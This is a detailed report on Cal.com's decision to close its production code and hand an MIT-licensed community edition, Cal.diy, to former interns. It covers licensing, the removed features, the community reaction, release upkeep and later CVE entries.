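Williams appointed former Cal.com interns as Cal.diy's official maintainers. During their internships they had built features, reviewed other people's changes and fixed problems in the live product, so they already knew the large and complicated codebase. He did not say how many there were or whether the company would pay them. Cal.com's engineers would focus on the commercial product.

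The company describes Cal.diy in the README as "community-maintained", but it chose the first maintainers and kept the repository in its own GitHub account. The company also says in the README that contributions to Cal.diy "do not flow to Cal.com's production platform", which answers a suspicion voiced on Hacker News that it wanted volunteers to fix its paid product for free.

The new maintainers inherited 53 GitHub Actions workflows, compared with 62 in the private repository. These are scripts that automatically run jobs such as tests whenever the code changes, and they are unrelated to the Workflows feature that the company removed. Most of the conversion work was in the private repository, where the engineers had to edit nearly every script because it referred to the old repository.

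Cal.diy's tests against Google and Stripe were not running on the day of the handover because they needed credentials, which Williams wrote that the new maintainers would supply "soon". Until they did, a change could break calendar connections or payments without those tests catching it. The passing checks he reported before the rename were evidence only that the code worked at that point.

### Security fixes before the handover

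While the company maintained both repositories, its engineers copied security fixes from the public code to the private code and vice versa, a practice called backporting.

Two of Williams's examples were updates that replaced versions of outside components with critical vulnerabilities: axios, which sends web requests, and handlebars, which fills in text templates. Other fixes were in Cal.com's own code. One stopped attackers from tricking the server into sending requests to itself, which could let them reach services not exposed to the internet. Another added a signed, one-time value to the process of connecting an outside account so that a malicious website could not forge the final step. A third stopped users from changing an ID number in a request to reach other people's records.

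These serious repairs support his statement that the company treated the public repository as "a production codebase, not an afterthought" during this period, but they do not show that Cal.diy received every fix. In the changelog for version 6.4, Puac listed three security repairs that Williams did not mention. They blocked HTML code in booking notes, stopped certain booking fields from revealing an organiser's hidden email address, and added a missing permission check for charging payments. All three concern bookings or payments, which Cal.diy kept. Williams was giving examples, so the engineers may have copied these repairs too.

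Williams wrote about backporting in the past tense and did not promise to continue it. He said he aimed to hand over Cal.diy "in a solid state from a security perspective", after which its new maintainers would look after the code.

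## The change of licence from AGPL to MIT

The open part of Cal.com's old repository was under the AGPL, but the company released Cal.diy to its new maintainers under MIT. Cal.com had abandoned MIT several years earlier to keep large competitors from exploiting its work. Outsiders had written some of the code, so the company needed the right to relicense their work, both to release it under MIT and to use it in a closed product.

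### What the two licences require

Both licences let anyone run, copy, change and sell the software for any purpose. MIT's only condition is that copies of the software, or of substantial portions of it, include the copyright notice and the licence text, so users of MIT-licensed code don't have to publish their changes.

The AGPL is a copyleft licence, which means that anyone who passes on a copy of the program, changed or not, must do so under the same terms and make the source code available. The ordinary GPL works in much the same way, but people who use a program through a website never receive a copy of it, so the operator can modify a GPL program without sharing the source code.

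Section 13 of the AGPL closes that gap. Anyone who modifies the program must "prominently offer" the modified version's source code to all users who can interact with that version remotely through a computer network. The source must be available from a network server at no charge. It includes the scripts needed to build and install the program, but not the data stored in it.

Running an unmodified copy does not trigger section 13 of the AGPL. Anyone who runs a modified copy has to offer its source code only to the people who use it, and does not have to send changes back to the original developers. For a scheduling program, the users probably include clients who open a booking page as well as people with accounts.

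### The company's reason for choosing MIT

Williams wrote that Cal.diy's purpose, unlike Cal.com's, was "giving the community the most permissive scheduling platform possible", and that MIT suited it better. Puac told customers that MIT was "widely considered the most liberal and popular open-source license".

Neither explained why the company no longer worried about the danger that had led it to drop MIT. When Pumfleet announced the AGPL, he quoted the analytics company Plausible, which wrote that the licence stops corporations from "parasitically competing" with an open-source project. Under MIT, Calendly or anyone else can put Cal.diy's code into a closed product. The most likely reason is that the company now has less to lose, because a competitor who takes Cal.diy gets a personal booking program without most of the features Cal.com charges for.

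The MIT licence also lets Cal.com, like anyone else, use outsiders' improvements to Cal.diy in a closed product without asking them to sign anything, whereas under the AGPL it would have needed their permission. The company says that contributions do not go into its production platform, but the licence would allow it.

### Who could agree to the change

The copyright in code belongs to the person who wrote it, or usually to their employer if they wrote it at work. A company that accepts code from outsiders therefore does not own the whole program, and can change the licence only as far as those outsiders have allowed.

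The move from MIT to the AGPL was easy because MIT lets anyone include the code in an AGPL program. Moving back is harder because the AGPL does not let recipients remove its conditions. Without an earlier agreement, the company would have had to ask every outside author for permission or replace their code. The encryption project OpenSSL had to involve its community in this way when it changed its licence. jejb, a commenter on the Linux news site LWN, wrote that "relicensing should be a hassle".

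Many companies avoid the problem with a contributor licence agreement (CLA), which contributors accept before the project takes their code. Kyle Mitchell, a lawyer who writes about software licensing, explains in *Real and Imagined CLA Overreach* (2023) that contributors who agree to a CLA keep ownership of their code and can license it to others on different terms. They give the company a licence, and if it is broad enough, the company can release their code on new terms.

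Cal.com had such agreements. In Richelsen's *Cal.com Longevity Guarantee* (2022), the founders said that if support for the code ever ended, they would relicense it as MIT "in accordance with our contributor license agreements". A copy of the old README from around the end of 2025, *Cal.com*, has a table comparing the AGPL and enterprise editions. The table has a row called "Requires CLA", which suggests that at least one edition required such an agreement.

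The contributor guide, *Introduction*, explains how to test and submit a change but does not mention a contributor licence agreement (CLA). The copy of the repository on the code-hosting site Morph, *Cal.com*, has no CLA file at its top level either. This is weak evidence against a CLA, since many projects collect signatures through an automated service when somebody proposes a change.

The wording of the agreement is unconfirmed, as is the date the company began to require it. It very probably granted a right to relicense, because the founders could not otherwise have promised to put other people's code under MIT. The company also needed that right for the commercial licences it sold to people who did not want to follow the AGPL.

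Cal.com also needed this right to close its production code. Without it, section 13 of the AGPL would have applied to Cal.com's hosted service wherever that service used outsiders' AGPL code. The company would have had to offer its users the source code or rewrite the outsiders' parts.

### Whether the AGPL could have prevented the closure

In the Hacker News thread *Cal.diy*, several people accused Cal.com of a bait and switch, and one wrote that they preferred permissive licences to a "viral" one like the AGPL. nextaccountic replied that people who worry about such reversals should demand more AGPL software, calling the AGPL "the one license where one can't do a bait and switch", especially when a project accepts outside contributions.

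The argument works if many people own parts of an AGPL program and none of them has given the others special rights. Each owner, including the company that started the project, then has to follow the AGPL when using the others' code. Mitchell calls this "locking the project open" and gives Linux as an example. But the project may then be unable to change its licence, even for a good reason.

A contributor licence agreement (CLA) that lets one company relicense the code removes this protection. Cal.com's AGPL core included code from outside contributors, but the company still closed its product, while the AGPL continued to bind everyone else. A commenter, j1elo, proposed accepting contributions without making anyone sign something that "grants power to relicense", and thought this would prevent "future rug pulls".

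The dispute extends beyond Cal.com. *Happy Anniversary*, a blog post by an Amazon Web Services employee, responds to a claim that the chat platform Fluxer had created an "enshittification time bomb" by combining the AGPL with a CLA. The blogger thinks whether to contribute on such terms is a personal decision. Mitchell doubts that refusing to sign achieves much, because one contribution is rarely valuable enough to make a company change its policy.

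j1elo is right on the narrower point, and nextaccountic's claim needs a condition. The AGPL can keep the code open only if no single company holds the right to relicense it. Even then, a determined company could replace the outsiders' code, though that would take some work.

Under MIT, Cal.com or anyone else can base a closed version on Cal.diy's code, including other people's contributions, so refusing to sign a CLA would not protect the project as it could under the AGPL. The existing public version would remain available, but nobody would have to publish the source code of later versions.

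### Versions from before the split

The software companies HashiCorp, Elastic and MongoDB all put new versions under stricter terms, but their earlier releases remained available under the original open terms. After HashiCorp's change in 2023, Mitchell wrote that "relicensing is not revocation". He and his legal colleagues seriously doubt that a company could revoke such terms under US law. The AGPL also states that the rights it grants are irrevocable as long as the user meets its conditions.

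Anyone with a copy of Cal.com's AGPL code from March 2026 can keep using, changing and sharing it under the AGPL. If the same code is in Cal.diy, they can choose MIT instead. AGPL code that the company removed from Cal.diy is available only under the AGPL.

The old Enterprise Edition code never had an open-source licence. People are therefore free to use only the AGPL part of the repository's history, although a commenter in the Hacker News thread thought they could use everything still in it. Cal.diy's MIT licence does not cover the enterprise code, because the company removed that code before releasing Cal.diy.

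When Cal.com's engineers handed over the public repository in April 2026, the company relicensed only the open part of the code under MIT. It evidently did not think the founders' 2022 guarantee applied. The company is still in business, develops the product in a private repository and keeps Cal.diy in its own GitHub account, though a critic could argue that the guarantee should have made the enterprise code MIT as well.

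### The former licences of the removed features

Self-hosters had long found it hard to learn what was free. In the GitHub discussion *Self-hosted free license*, one asked, "Why is everyone so secretive and evasive???" and wanted a comparison chart. Someone apparently from the company eventually answered that the AGPL covered everything in the repository except one folder, packages/features/ee. The API later had its own enterprise folder with a separate licence file, which Mann links to.

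Old copies of the repository show some of what these folders contained. The change history beside the enterprise folder's README, *Enterprise Edition*, shows that the folder already held the code for signing up through single sign-on in February 2022. A copy of *Enterprise Edition* from that May shows that the company had added impersonation. The development firm Thinkthroo links to a file for upgrading teams in packages/features/ee/teams. For Organizations, Insights and Workflows, the only evidence is the company's description of them as "EE-only" in the Cal.diy README.

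| Removed feature | Former licence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | Commercial, at least in part | Code in the enterprise folder |
| SAML single sign-on | Commercial | Code in the enterprise folder in 2022 |
| Impersonation | Commercial | Code in the enterprise folder in 2022 |
| Organizations | Commercial, according to the company | Cal.diy README |
| Insights | Commercial, according to the company | Cal.diy README |
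| Workflows | Commercial, according to the company | Cal.diy README |
| Routing forms | Possibly AGPL; unconfirmed | Williams describes them as an app-store package |
| Booking audit | Unconfirmed | Williams calls it an enterprise feature |
| Enterprise UI | Unconfirmed | Williams's name for a mixed group of screens |
| Instant booking | Unconfirmed | None on its folder or licence |
| AI Phone | Unconfirmed | None on its folder or licence |
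| Attributes and segments | Unconfirmed | None on their folder or licence |
| API v1 | Unconfirmed | None on its folder or licence |

Routing forms are the most likely exception to Williams's statement that Cal.diy kept every free feature. He calls them a "routing forms app-store package", and the app store was outside the enterprise folder named in the GitHub discussion. If code outside that folder was still free software in April 2026, and the package had no licence of its own, then the company removed a free feature. In that case, Puac's similar assurance to customers was also wrong.

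The company probably also removed some AGPL code that connected the core to paid features. Williams mentions references to Workflows throughout the booking code, and impersonation code in the booking and calendar functions. Both fit with *is it really FOSS?*, which found that the AGPL code appeared to depend on the commercial code. Removing such connections did not take away a free feature, and it let self-hosters run the program without any commercially licensed code.

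A feature's folder also does not show whether self-hosters could use it without paying. In *fix*, a code change proposed two days before the closure, the contributor ousamabenyounes described a bug in API v2's licence check. A self-hosted server rejected API keys unless it had a valid enterprise licence, and the bug locked out paying customers too. The check was outside the API's enterprise folder, so it was probably AGPL code that a self-hoster could legally have changed. Cal.diy includes API v2 and, according to its README, needs no licence key, so self-hosters may have gained a feature.

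Williams's statement is therefore well supported for teams, single sign-on and impersonation. It is plausible for the three features the company calls enterprise-only, doubtful for routing forms, and unproven for the rest.

### A firm that builds a closed product on Cal.diy

Suppose a company that sells software to dental clinics adds Cal.diy's booking pages to its product. It changes the code, charges clinics a monthly fee and keeps its source code private. The MIT licence allows this. If the company gives clinics a copy to install, it must include Cal.diy's copyright notice and licence text, but not its own source code. Under the AGPL, it would have had to offer its source code to the clinics, and probably to patients who booked online.

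The company's advice in the README to use Cal.diy only for personal, non-production purposes does not prevent this either, because it is not a condition of the licence. But the dental firm takes on the risk, since MIT disclaims liability for damage caused by the software, although one commenter on Hacker News doubted that courts would always uphold such a disclaimer. The firm also cannot call its product Cal.com, a trademark that Richelsen says belongs solely to the company.

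A careful firm would ask Cal.com whether every outside contributor had signed the CLA. The AGPL would still apply to code from anyone who had neither signed it nor otherwise agreed to MIT, regardless of the licence file.

### A host that runs the last AGPL version with changes

A hosting business might prefer the last AGPL version for a feature missing from Cal.diy, such as routing forms, if those were AGPL. The business can charge customers for the service and owes Cal.com nothing for the AGPL code. If it changes the program, even to fix a security flaw, it must offer users the source code of the version it runs. A clear link on the dashboard and each booking page to a free download would be a sensible way to do this.

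A host without a subscription would also have to remove the enterprise folders, which came with the same download. This could take a lot of work if the core depended on those folders as much as the reviewers thought.

A host running its own AGPL version can copy later fixes from Cal.diy, because MIT code can go into an AGPL program as long as its licence notice stays with it. Cal.diy's maintainers cannot copy the host's own AGPL changes back and release them under MIT unless the host agrees.

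### A developer who copies the old enterprise folders

A developer who misses team scheduling could copy the old teams folder from the repository's history into Cal.diy. The commercial licence limits production use, and the company published a key for local development in *Manage an enterprise license key*, so it evidently expected people to test the code without a subscription. But the developer would need a valid subscription to take real bookings with the copied code, even if the development key worked on a public server.

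The developer also has no right to release Cal.com's enterprise code under the MIT licence as part of the combined program. If they released it that way, people who relied on the MIT label could breach the commercial licence without knowing it.

The developer can instead write new code that does the same job, since copyright protects the code and not the idea of sharing bookings among colleagues. One commenter on Hacker News was tempted to do this for all the paid features and noted that the company had supplied a list of them. He found the web address cal.ws on sale for $630 and thought the AI needed to write the code would cost less than the address.

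## The charge that Cal.diy is a crippled edition

FOSS Force wrote that Cal.com was releasing a "crippled 'community' edition to keep its cred". It also called Cal.diy a "hush puppy", meaning a scrap to keep the dogs quiet, and said it "looks a whole lot like crippleware". Crippleware is an insulting name for software whose publisher has removed important functions so that users will buy the full version.

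The writer admitted to judging Cal.diy "without even trying it on for size" and named no missing functions. The article's only information about the edition was a passage quoted from Pumfleet's announcement. The charge was therefore a guess, though it could still be right.

The charge combines three claims: that Cal.diy lacks important functions, that Cal.com withheld them to sell its paid product, and that the release serves the company's reputation. Comparing features can settle most of the first claim. The other two are about motive, and the evidence for them is mainly what the company said and which features it made free and which it charges for.

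### How open-source software can be deliberately limited

Cal.com writes in the *Cal.diy* README that the code is "100% open source". This is true, but it does not answer FOSS Force's charge that the edition is crippled. An open-source licence sets out what people may do with the code they receive. It does not oblige the publisher to release any particular code, so a company can delete half of a program's features and release the rest under the same MIT licence it could have used for the complete program. Open-core companies make a similar choice when they decide which features to give away.

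The licence lets anyone add the features Cal.diy lacks and use the result for business, as QuantiMeet did with team scheduling for its hosted version. This takes time or money, but it doesn't require Cal.com's permission. By contrast, someone with a closed-source trial program that can't save files usually has no right to fix it.

The old free edition was in one respect closer to ordinary crippleware than Cal.diy is. Its download included enterprise code that self-hosters could not use in production without a subscription, under the licence quoted in Mann's note *Cal.com*. Cal.diy has no locked features and needs no licence key. Cal.com also removed the screens that advertised and activated the enterprise edition, so Cal.diy contains less promotion of the paid product than the old edition did.

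### Which functions are missing, and for whom

It's FOSS made the comparison that FOSS Force had skipped. Its writer, Sourav Rudra, found that Cal.diy has the essentials of personal scheduling but concluded that "a fair bit is missing". Most of his list matches the one Williams had published. He added to the list SCIM directory sync, which automatically creates and closes staff accounts when people join or leave a company.

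Cal.diy is much smaller than the paid product but much closer to the free part of the old repository, because several of the most important missing features already required a commercial licence, though routing forms may have been an exception. A reader of FOSS Force could easily have taken "crippled" to mean that Cal.com had cut down a program it used to give away. The evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence that Cal.diy lacks much of the paid product.

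Some users did report a loss. In the Hacker News thread *Cal.diy*, theturtletalks, who runs a directory of open-source alternatives and hosts a copy of Cal.com, complained that the company was going to "strip even more features". Another commenter asked whether it was removing anything from the open-source version. theturtletalks answered that his own installation had team features and that, according to the documentation, the new edition would not. He did not say whether he had a subscription. If he was using team features from the enterprise code without one, he was losing something he had not been entitled to use in production.

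Before the split, a user called Alf made a similar accusation on Product Hunt, writing that Cal.com had attracted a community with "team member functions" and then moved them behind a paywall. The review gives no version number or date for the change, so the claim is hard to check, but it is consistent with there being team code in the enterprise folder. If Alf was right, Cal.com took team features away from free users before Cal.diy existed.

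In *What are your thoughts on cal.com changing to cal.diy?*, the Lemmy user neon_nova was disappointed that Cal.diy lacked the hosted service's team features, but had only hoped for them and so had lost nothing. The features matter because neon_nova's clients need one calendar for booking a service and don't care which contractor does the work. Most competing products gave each contractor a separate calendar, which confused clients who just wanted someone at seven in the evening, and Cal.diy would have had the same problem.

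For teams, FOSS Force was therefore right that important functions are missing. But "crippled" poorly describes what an individual gets, since Cal.diy can still take bookings, check calendars and collect payments. Someone working alone mainly loses automatic reminders.

### The warning against production use

At the top of the *Cal.diy* README, Cal.com warns readers to use the software at their own risk and says it is "strictly recommended for personal, non-production use". Directly below, the company advises anyone who needs "commercial and enterprise-ready scheduling infrastructure" to use Cal.com instead, either on the company's servers or by asking its sales department for access to the self-hosted edition.

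Taken literally, the warning rules out even a freelancer's booking page, because a page where clients book real appointments is in production. Yet further down the same document, Cal.com gives the command to prepare the database "in a production environment", explains how to make a production build, and links to several commercial hosting services. These instructions probably come from the old README. The program has no switch that separates personal from business use.

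The MIT licence does not make this advice a condition, so businesses can ignore it, and some already make money from the code. One seller on AWS Marketplace, Amazon's shop for software that runs on its cloud, offers Cal.diy installed on an Ubuntu server, with a five-day free trial.

Users disagreed about the purpose of the warning. In the *Cal.diy* thread, FlamingMoe pointed to a post on Cal.com's blog, apparently from about a year earlier, which said that companies with sensitive information could gain "an extra layer of security" by running open-source scheduling software on their own premises. FlamingMoe called the reversal a bait and switch. Ethee thought the warning was "more just a legal liability shield". On this reading, Cal.com was declining to recommend or support business use without forbidding it, and its earlier advice could still be correct for a company that ran the software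 properly.

Reubend replied that the MIT licence already disclaims liability. He suspected that the company wanted to prepare users for a lower standard of security fixes. When another commenter doubted that courts would always uphold the disclaimer, nextaccountic asked why a blog post should protect the company if its licence could not.

Ethee's explanation fits the first part of the notice quite well. Cal.com says there that self-hosting takes advanced knowledge of servers, databases and the protection of sensitive data, which is sensible advice from a company that no longer runs this code. The second part links to the sales department, which isn't necessary for protection from lawsuits. This part is a sales referral, even if it is also useful to a business that needs support.

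### The email about Docker images

The email about the end of public Docker images was blunter than the README. raphaelcosta posted part of it in the *Cal.diy* thread and said Cal.com had sent it to him. It said "your team will need to build the image yourselves" and continued, "Please do not use Cal.diy — it's not intended for enterprise use."

His post is the only source for the email, and it omits the date, the sender's name and the rest of the message. The email's advice agrees with the README. What it says about images agrees with the guide *Self-Host Cal.com (Cal.diy) with Docker*, but not with the README's link to an image, which may have been out of date. The email is probably genuine, but nobody else appears to have confirmed it.

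The phrase "your team" suggests that Cal.com was writing to a business. If that business was paying to host the enterprise edition, the advice was reasonable, because it would have lost features it was paying for by moving to Cal.diy. If it was using the free edition, Cal.com was warning an existing user away from that edition's official successor. raphaelcosta did not say which edition he used.

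The email only partly supports FOSS Force's charge. Publishers of crippleware generally want potential customers to try the limited version, run into its limits and pay for more, but Cal.com told a potential user of Cal.diy not to start using it. If the email is accurate, the end of the Docker images is a clearer loss for free users than most of the removed features. Cal.com had promised self-hosters free images less than six months earlier.

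### Whether Cal.com withheld the features to sell them

Williams comes close to confirming this claim. He explained the difference between the two products in terms of commercial and enterprise features, and the company charges for most of those he listed. Pumfleet cited security as his reason for closing the production code, but neither man cited it as a reason for leaving these features out of Cal.diy.

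Leaving the team code out of Cal.diy hides little from attackers. Publishing less code gives them less to study, but the old team code is still in the public repository's history. Cal.com also chose to publish the booking system, which handles names, email addresses and appointments, so hiding the code that deals with sensitive data was probably not its main concern.

The commercial explanation fits a few removals less well. The company also retired API v1 in its paid product. Cal.com's free hosted plan includes workflows, so a self-hoster who wants basic reminders can get them there. That may still help the company by bringing the user onto a service that sells upgrades.

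Even so, Cal.com had an ordinary business reason to hold back the paid features. It was already selling them to companies that hosted their own copies. If it had released them under the MIT license, those customers could have kept using them without renewing their subscriptions, and competitors could have sold them too. FOSS Force's second claim is well supported if it means that Cal.com kept these features for paying customers, but there is no evidence that the company damaged the free core to make the paid product look better.

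Leaving out the features may not bring in many sales either. WhyOps, a technology blog, argued that a scheduling app is easy to copy and that customers stay mainly because they would otherwise have to replace their booking links and tell every client. Instead of going back to the paid plan, neon_nova started building a replacement with AI and hoped to have it on a test server by the end of the day. Another Lemmy user suggested that the money a large enough team would spend on subscriptions could pay a developer to add the missing parts to Cal.diy.

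### Whether security was an excuse

FOSS Force attacked Cal.com's plan, arguing that hiding code would not work. It did not accuse the company of inventing the security problem, and its writer found it refreshing that Cal.com had not blamed open source for being a bad business. Others accused Cal.com of using AI as a cover for commercial reasons.

In It's FOSS, Rudra wondered "whether AI was the catalyst or the perfect scapegoat" for closing the code. He offered no evidence and joked in the next sentence that he liked "yapping like this". In the *Cal.diy* thread, hungryhobbit was ready to bet $100 that the company had business reasons, and compared it to employers who describe unpopular layoffs as AI efficiency gains. luma thought that only the excuse was new, since companies use open source to find users and then drop it when they want revenue.

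Sacra reached a similar conclusion by comparing Cal.com's move with licence changes at HashiCorp, Elastic and Redis, which it said had wanted to protect their enterprise revenue from "self-hosted free-riders". Sacra dates Cal.com's move to April 2025, a year too early, and the passage relies on the resemblance to other companies without citing any statement from Cal.com. The comparison is also imperfect because Cal.com's old commercial licence already required businesses to pay for enterprise features. The closure mainly added protection against people who ignored that licence. But it also stopped competitors from hosting Cal.com's latest core under the AGPL, which is a commercial advantage whatever the motive.

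Neither founder appears to have replied to the word "crippleware". The closest reply came from someone writing on behalf of Cal.com in an online discussion of Strix's article, who said the company had been very profitable for five years as an open-source business, was growing by 300% a year, and would lose more commercially than it gained by closing the code.

The claim about profits is hard to accept as it stands. According to Sacra, Cal.com was only approaching its first profitable month in mid-2023, less than three years before the closure. The claim that the company would lose business by closing the code is more believable. In the *Cal.diy* thread, lrvick said they planned to cancel two companies' Cal.com subscriptions and move them to Cal.diy or something similar. When someone pointed out that Cal.com was also behind Cal.diy, lrvick said this did not matter, because the objection was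 to paying for hosted software that a customer could not leave without losing features. lrvick is only one angry customer, and the company has not published figures showing whether many others did the same.

The commercial motive therefore remains a suspicion. Cal.com may have worried about AI attacks and also welcomed a reason to stop publishing its work. Internal messages from the months before April might show which mattered more, but none are public.

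### Whether the release was meant to keep the company's credibility

In the post announcing that Cal.com's product was no longer open, Pumfleet wrote that "we still care deeply about open source" and gave this as the reason for releasing Cal.diy. He was using the release as evidence of the company's good faith, and to that extent FOSS Force's third claim is a hostile description of what he wrote.

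The company had a reputation to protect. When Pumfleet founded it, he wrote that the limitations of existing scheduling products "could only be solved by open source", according to a ZDNET passage reproduced on Slashdot. In a post before the closure about building an open-source company, he said that outsiders had contributed everything from small bug fixes to "huge features". Sacra reports that developers found the project on GitHub and hosted it themselves, and that some later became paying customers. Pumfleet continued to discuss open source publicly after the closure. apenwarr's *open source in the agentic era* (2026) describes their conversation at Web Summit in May as a discussion of how AI agents and open-source communities might improve each other.

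However, Cal.com was quite open about what it had done. FOSS Force conceded that the commercial product's new licence "doesn't even pretend to look like open source". Pumfleet put "going closed source" in his headline, and Cal.com distinguishes Cal.diy from its production platform in the README. If the company had wanted only a symbol of its past, it could have frozen the old repository and left it online, which would have been less work than removing the commercial code, changing the licence and finding maintainers.

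OsrsNeedsf2P suggested in the *Cal.diy* thread that Cal.com had another motive, which was to pre-empt a community fork. When HashiCorp and Redis changed their licences, developers responded by starting OpenTofu and Valkey, independent projects based on the last open versions. By making its own community edition, Cal.com kept the original repository and chose who would maintain it. miki123211 doubted that a fork was much of a threat, reasoning that if the free edition were widely used, someone would already have forked it. Both were speculating, but a wish to pre-empt a fork explains the effort put into the handover at least as well as a wish for good publicity does.

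Cal.com got little goodwill from the people who commented in the first weeks. A user on Discourse's forum asked why anyone would now do anything for the company's "hobbyist 'fork'" and said that Cal.com had thrown away the trust it had built. On Hacker News, dwedge objected to the description of Cal.diy as "the open source community edition" and asked who had decided that it was the one. After learning that Cal.com had, dwedge left the comment up and said that this only made the wording more distasteful. Such threads attract people who are already annoyed, so they are poor evidence of what most customers thought. FOSS Force was right that Cal.com used the release to defend its reputation, but nobody has shown that this was why the company released Cal.diy.

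## May to November 2026: upkeep, releases and reported vulnerabilities

Cal.diy's maintainers were still changing the code in November 2026 but had not published a numbered release in the seven months since taking over. Between May and August, security databases published ten CVE entries for the repository. The most serious of the flaws with no known fix allows attacks on visitors to a booking page.

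### Commits without a release

On 13 November, OpenAlternative's entry *Cal.com* listed the latest commit as one hour old. Another copy of the entry, probably from late November, lists it as 15 days old. Neither copy shows what the commits changed, and a commit can be a spelling correction or a security fix.

Development of Cal.diy seems to have slowed a great deal. The company's repository had 16,437 commits on 31 May, and a personal fork had 16,478 on 19 July. That is 41 more in seven weeks, or fewer than one a day, compared with an average of almost nine a day in the five years before the split. The comparison is rough because the fork may include its owner's own commits or lack some recent ones from the company's repository.

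Outsiders remained busier than that. GitHub numbers a repository's problem reports and proposed changes in a single series. The highest-numbered change in version 6.2.0 is 27,965, and by July somebody had proposed a security fix numbered 29,681. People had therefore filed about 1,700 reports and proposed changes in under five months, though some came in the weeks before the split.

It is unclear who decides which proposals to accept. Williams gave the job to former Cal.com interns but didn't name them. The company invites contributions in the README but doesn't say who approves them.

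The latest release throughout this period was 6.2.0, which NewReleases listed under the old repository name on 2 March. NewReleases' *github calcom/cal.diy v6.2.0* lists the same 23 changes under the new name. On 30 May, the list of recent releases in *github calcom/cal.diy v5.8.4* still began with 6.2.0, and OpenAlternative gave the same version in November.

Cal.com tagged 48 versions, from 5.9.0 to 6.2.0, between November 2025 and early March 2026, or about three a week. It stopped tagging public versions about six weeks before it handed over the repository. By the handover, its commercial product had reached 6.4. The new maintainers had not tagged a new version by November 2026.

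### People who install only tagged versions

Many self-hosters install only tagged releases, because the latest code may contain unfinished work. They cannot yet install the stripped-down, MIT-licensed Cal.diy. Version 6.2.0 is the old Cal.com under a new repository name, with the enterprise code and the old licences. One of its 23 changes repairs the page that lists a team's members.

In the README, the company tells operators who want to upgrade to download the current code, install any new components, apply database changes and restart the server. This gives them every fix the maintainers have accepted, along with any other changes, but no new version number to compare with a security notice. A cautious operator can instead choose one commit, test it on a copy of the database and stay on it until there is a reason to move. This would be routine for a professional developer, but it is a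 lot to ask of a freelancer with one booking page.

NewReleases offers to notify people when a new version of Cal.diy comes out. Anyone relying on it has had no reason since March to think their server needs attention.

### Docker images and hosting services

Puac wrote in *Docker files now officially maintained* that the company's automatic process built Docker images "on each release". With no releases, it would have built none, even if the new maintainers had kept it running.

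The README of 31 May included an example command for downloading version 5.6.19 of an image. That version is older than 5.8.4, which came out around the end of October 2025, months before the name Cal.diy existed. The company probably just replaced the old name throughout the document. The example is therefore weak evidence that a Cal.diy image exists, and El Haddad's advice to build from source seems safer.

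Building an image is more awkward than downloading one, because the operator needs a working database during the build and has to supply the same secret keys then and afterwards.

Several hosting companies offer to do some of this work. The README has links for installing Cal.diy on Railway, Northflank, Vercel, Render and Elestio, although Vercel's free plan is too limited for it. OpenAlternative advertises a one-click installer from Hostinger. Mann tags both his notes, *Cal.com* and *Cal.diy*, as apps for Cloudron, which packages server software for easy installation.

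None of these pages gives the version a customer would receive. OpenAlternative still lists Hostinger's installer as Cal.com, so it may well install code from before the split. A customer would need to ask the host which version it installs, which licence covers that version, and who applies security fixes.

### Stars and forks

OpenAlternative counted 50,009 stars for Cal.diy's repository on 13 November, 1,011 more than 30 days earlier. Most date from before the split, so the total cannot measure Cal.diy's use. The roughly 9,000 added since April are better evidence of interest, but not of use. Some of these probably came from people looking for the commercial product, because OpenAlternative lists the repository as "Cal.com" and old links lead to Cal.diy.

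The program can collect anonymous usage data unless the operator turns this off. That data would give a better idea of how many servers run the program, but no such figures appear to be public.

Fork counts have the same weakness. The French government's source code catalogue, code.gouv.fr, lists a test copy of Cal.com that nobody has changed for over two years (*GitHub / betagouv / cal.com-test*). The catalogue now labels it a fork of Cal.diy, although the copy was made before Cal.diy existed.

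### Restored features and replacements

In October, the hosted service QuantiMeet added round-robin and collective events to Cal.diy's code. This is the clearest example of someone restoring features Cal.com removed. The MIT licence does not require QuantiMeet to publish its additions, so people who run their own servers may never benefit from them. No downloadable fork with team scheduling appears to have attracted a following by November.

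Commenters in the Hacker News thread *Cal.diy* suggested cal.rs as an alternative, and Lemmy user neon_nova decided to write a replacement.

Digital Escape Tools' *Tymeslot* describes an AGPL-licensed alternative. Tymeslot checks several calendars for conflicts, creates video rooms, takes payments through Stripe, sends automatic reminders and supports login through an outside identity service such as Okta. Its developers sell a managed version but include every feature in the free self-hosted one. For a consultant who needs reminders, it offers more than Cal.diy. The description covers individual availability in detail but does not mention round-robin scheduling, so a sales team should check for it before switching.

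### The CVE entries

Ten CVE numbers published between May and August 2026 refer to Cal.diy or its repository. Two describe the same flaw, so the ten cover nine flaws.

In cross-site request forgery, a malicious website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user did not intend. In server-side request forgery, an attacker makes the server send a request, possibly to a private system. In stored cross-site scripting, an attacker saves code on a page and other people's browsers run it. An open redirect lets an attacker build a link that starts at a trusted site and leads somewhere else.

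The table uses version 4 of the severity scoring system where a score exists and marks the exceptions.

| CVE | Published in 2026 | Type | Severity | Affected versions | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-9303 | 23 May | Cross-site request forgery | 2.1, low | Up to 4.9.4 | None named |
| CVE-2026-9304 | 23 May | Server-side request forgery | 1.3, low | Up to 4.9.4 | None named |
| CVE-2026-9349 | 24 May | Information disclosure | 5.0, medium (version 2) | Up to 4.9.4 | None named |
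| CVE-2026-63768 | 20 July | Open redirect | 5.3, medium | Up to and including 6.2.0 | Proposed; acceptance unconfirmed |
| CVE-2026-16624 | 22 July | Missing permission check | 9.6, critical (version 3.1) | Before 6.2.0 | Apparently 6.2.0 |
| CVE-2025-71389 | 23 July | Remote code execution | 10.0, critical | Before 5.9.9 | 5.9.9 |
| CVE-2024-58354 | 23 July | Takeover of the code repository | 8.5, high | Main branch | None named |
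| CVE-2024-58355, also numbered CVE-2024-58353 | 23 July | Stored cross-site scripting | 9.3, critical | Up to 4.7.15 | 4.7.16 |
| CVE-2026-57858 | 12 August | Stored cross-site scripting | 9.3, critical | 2.1.1 to 6.2.0 | None named |

Every version in the table predates the split, so Cal.diy's new maintainers did not introduce these flaws, although they became responsible for any that remained in the code.

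Several of the July entries concern old problems that had only just received a number, so the entries look worse than they are. CVE-2025-71389 came from Next.js, the outside framework on which Cal.com is built. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports in *CVE-2025-71389* (2026) that an attacker could run code on the server without logging in. The company had fixed this by 7 December 2025, when keithwillcode (evidently Williams) told self-hosters to upgrade to 5.9.9 in *Cal.com affected by CVE-2025-55182 and CVE-2025-66478* (2025). He offered them a tagged version, a patch to copy or a Docker image. After the split there was no new tag and apparently no image, so self-hosters could only copy patches or run the latest code.

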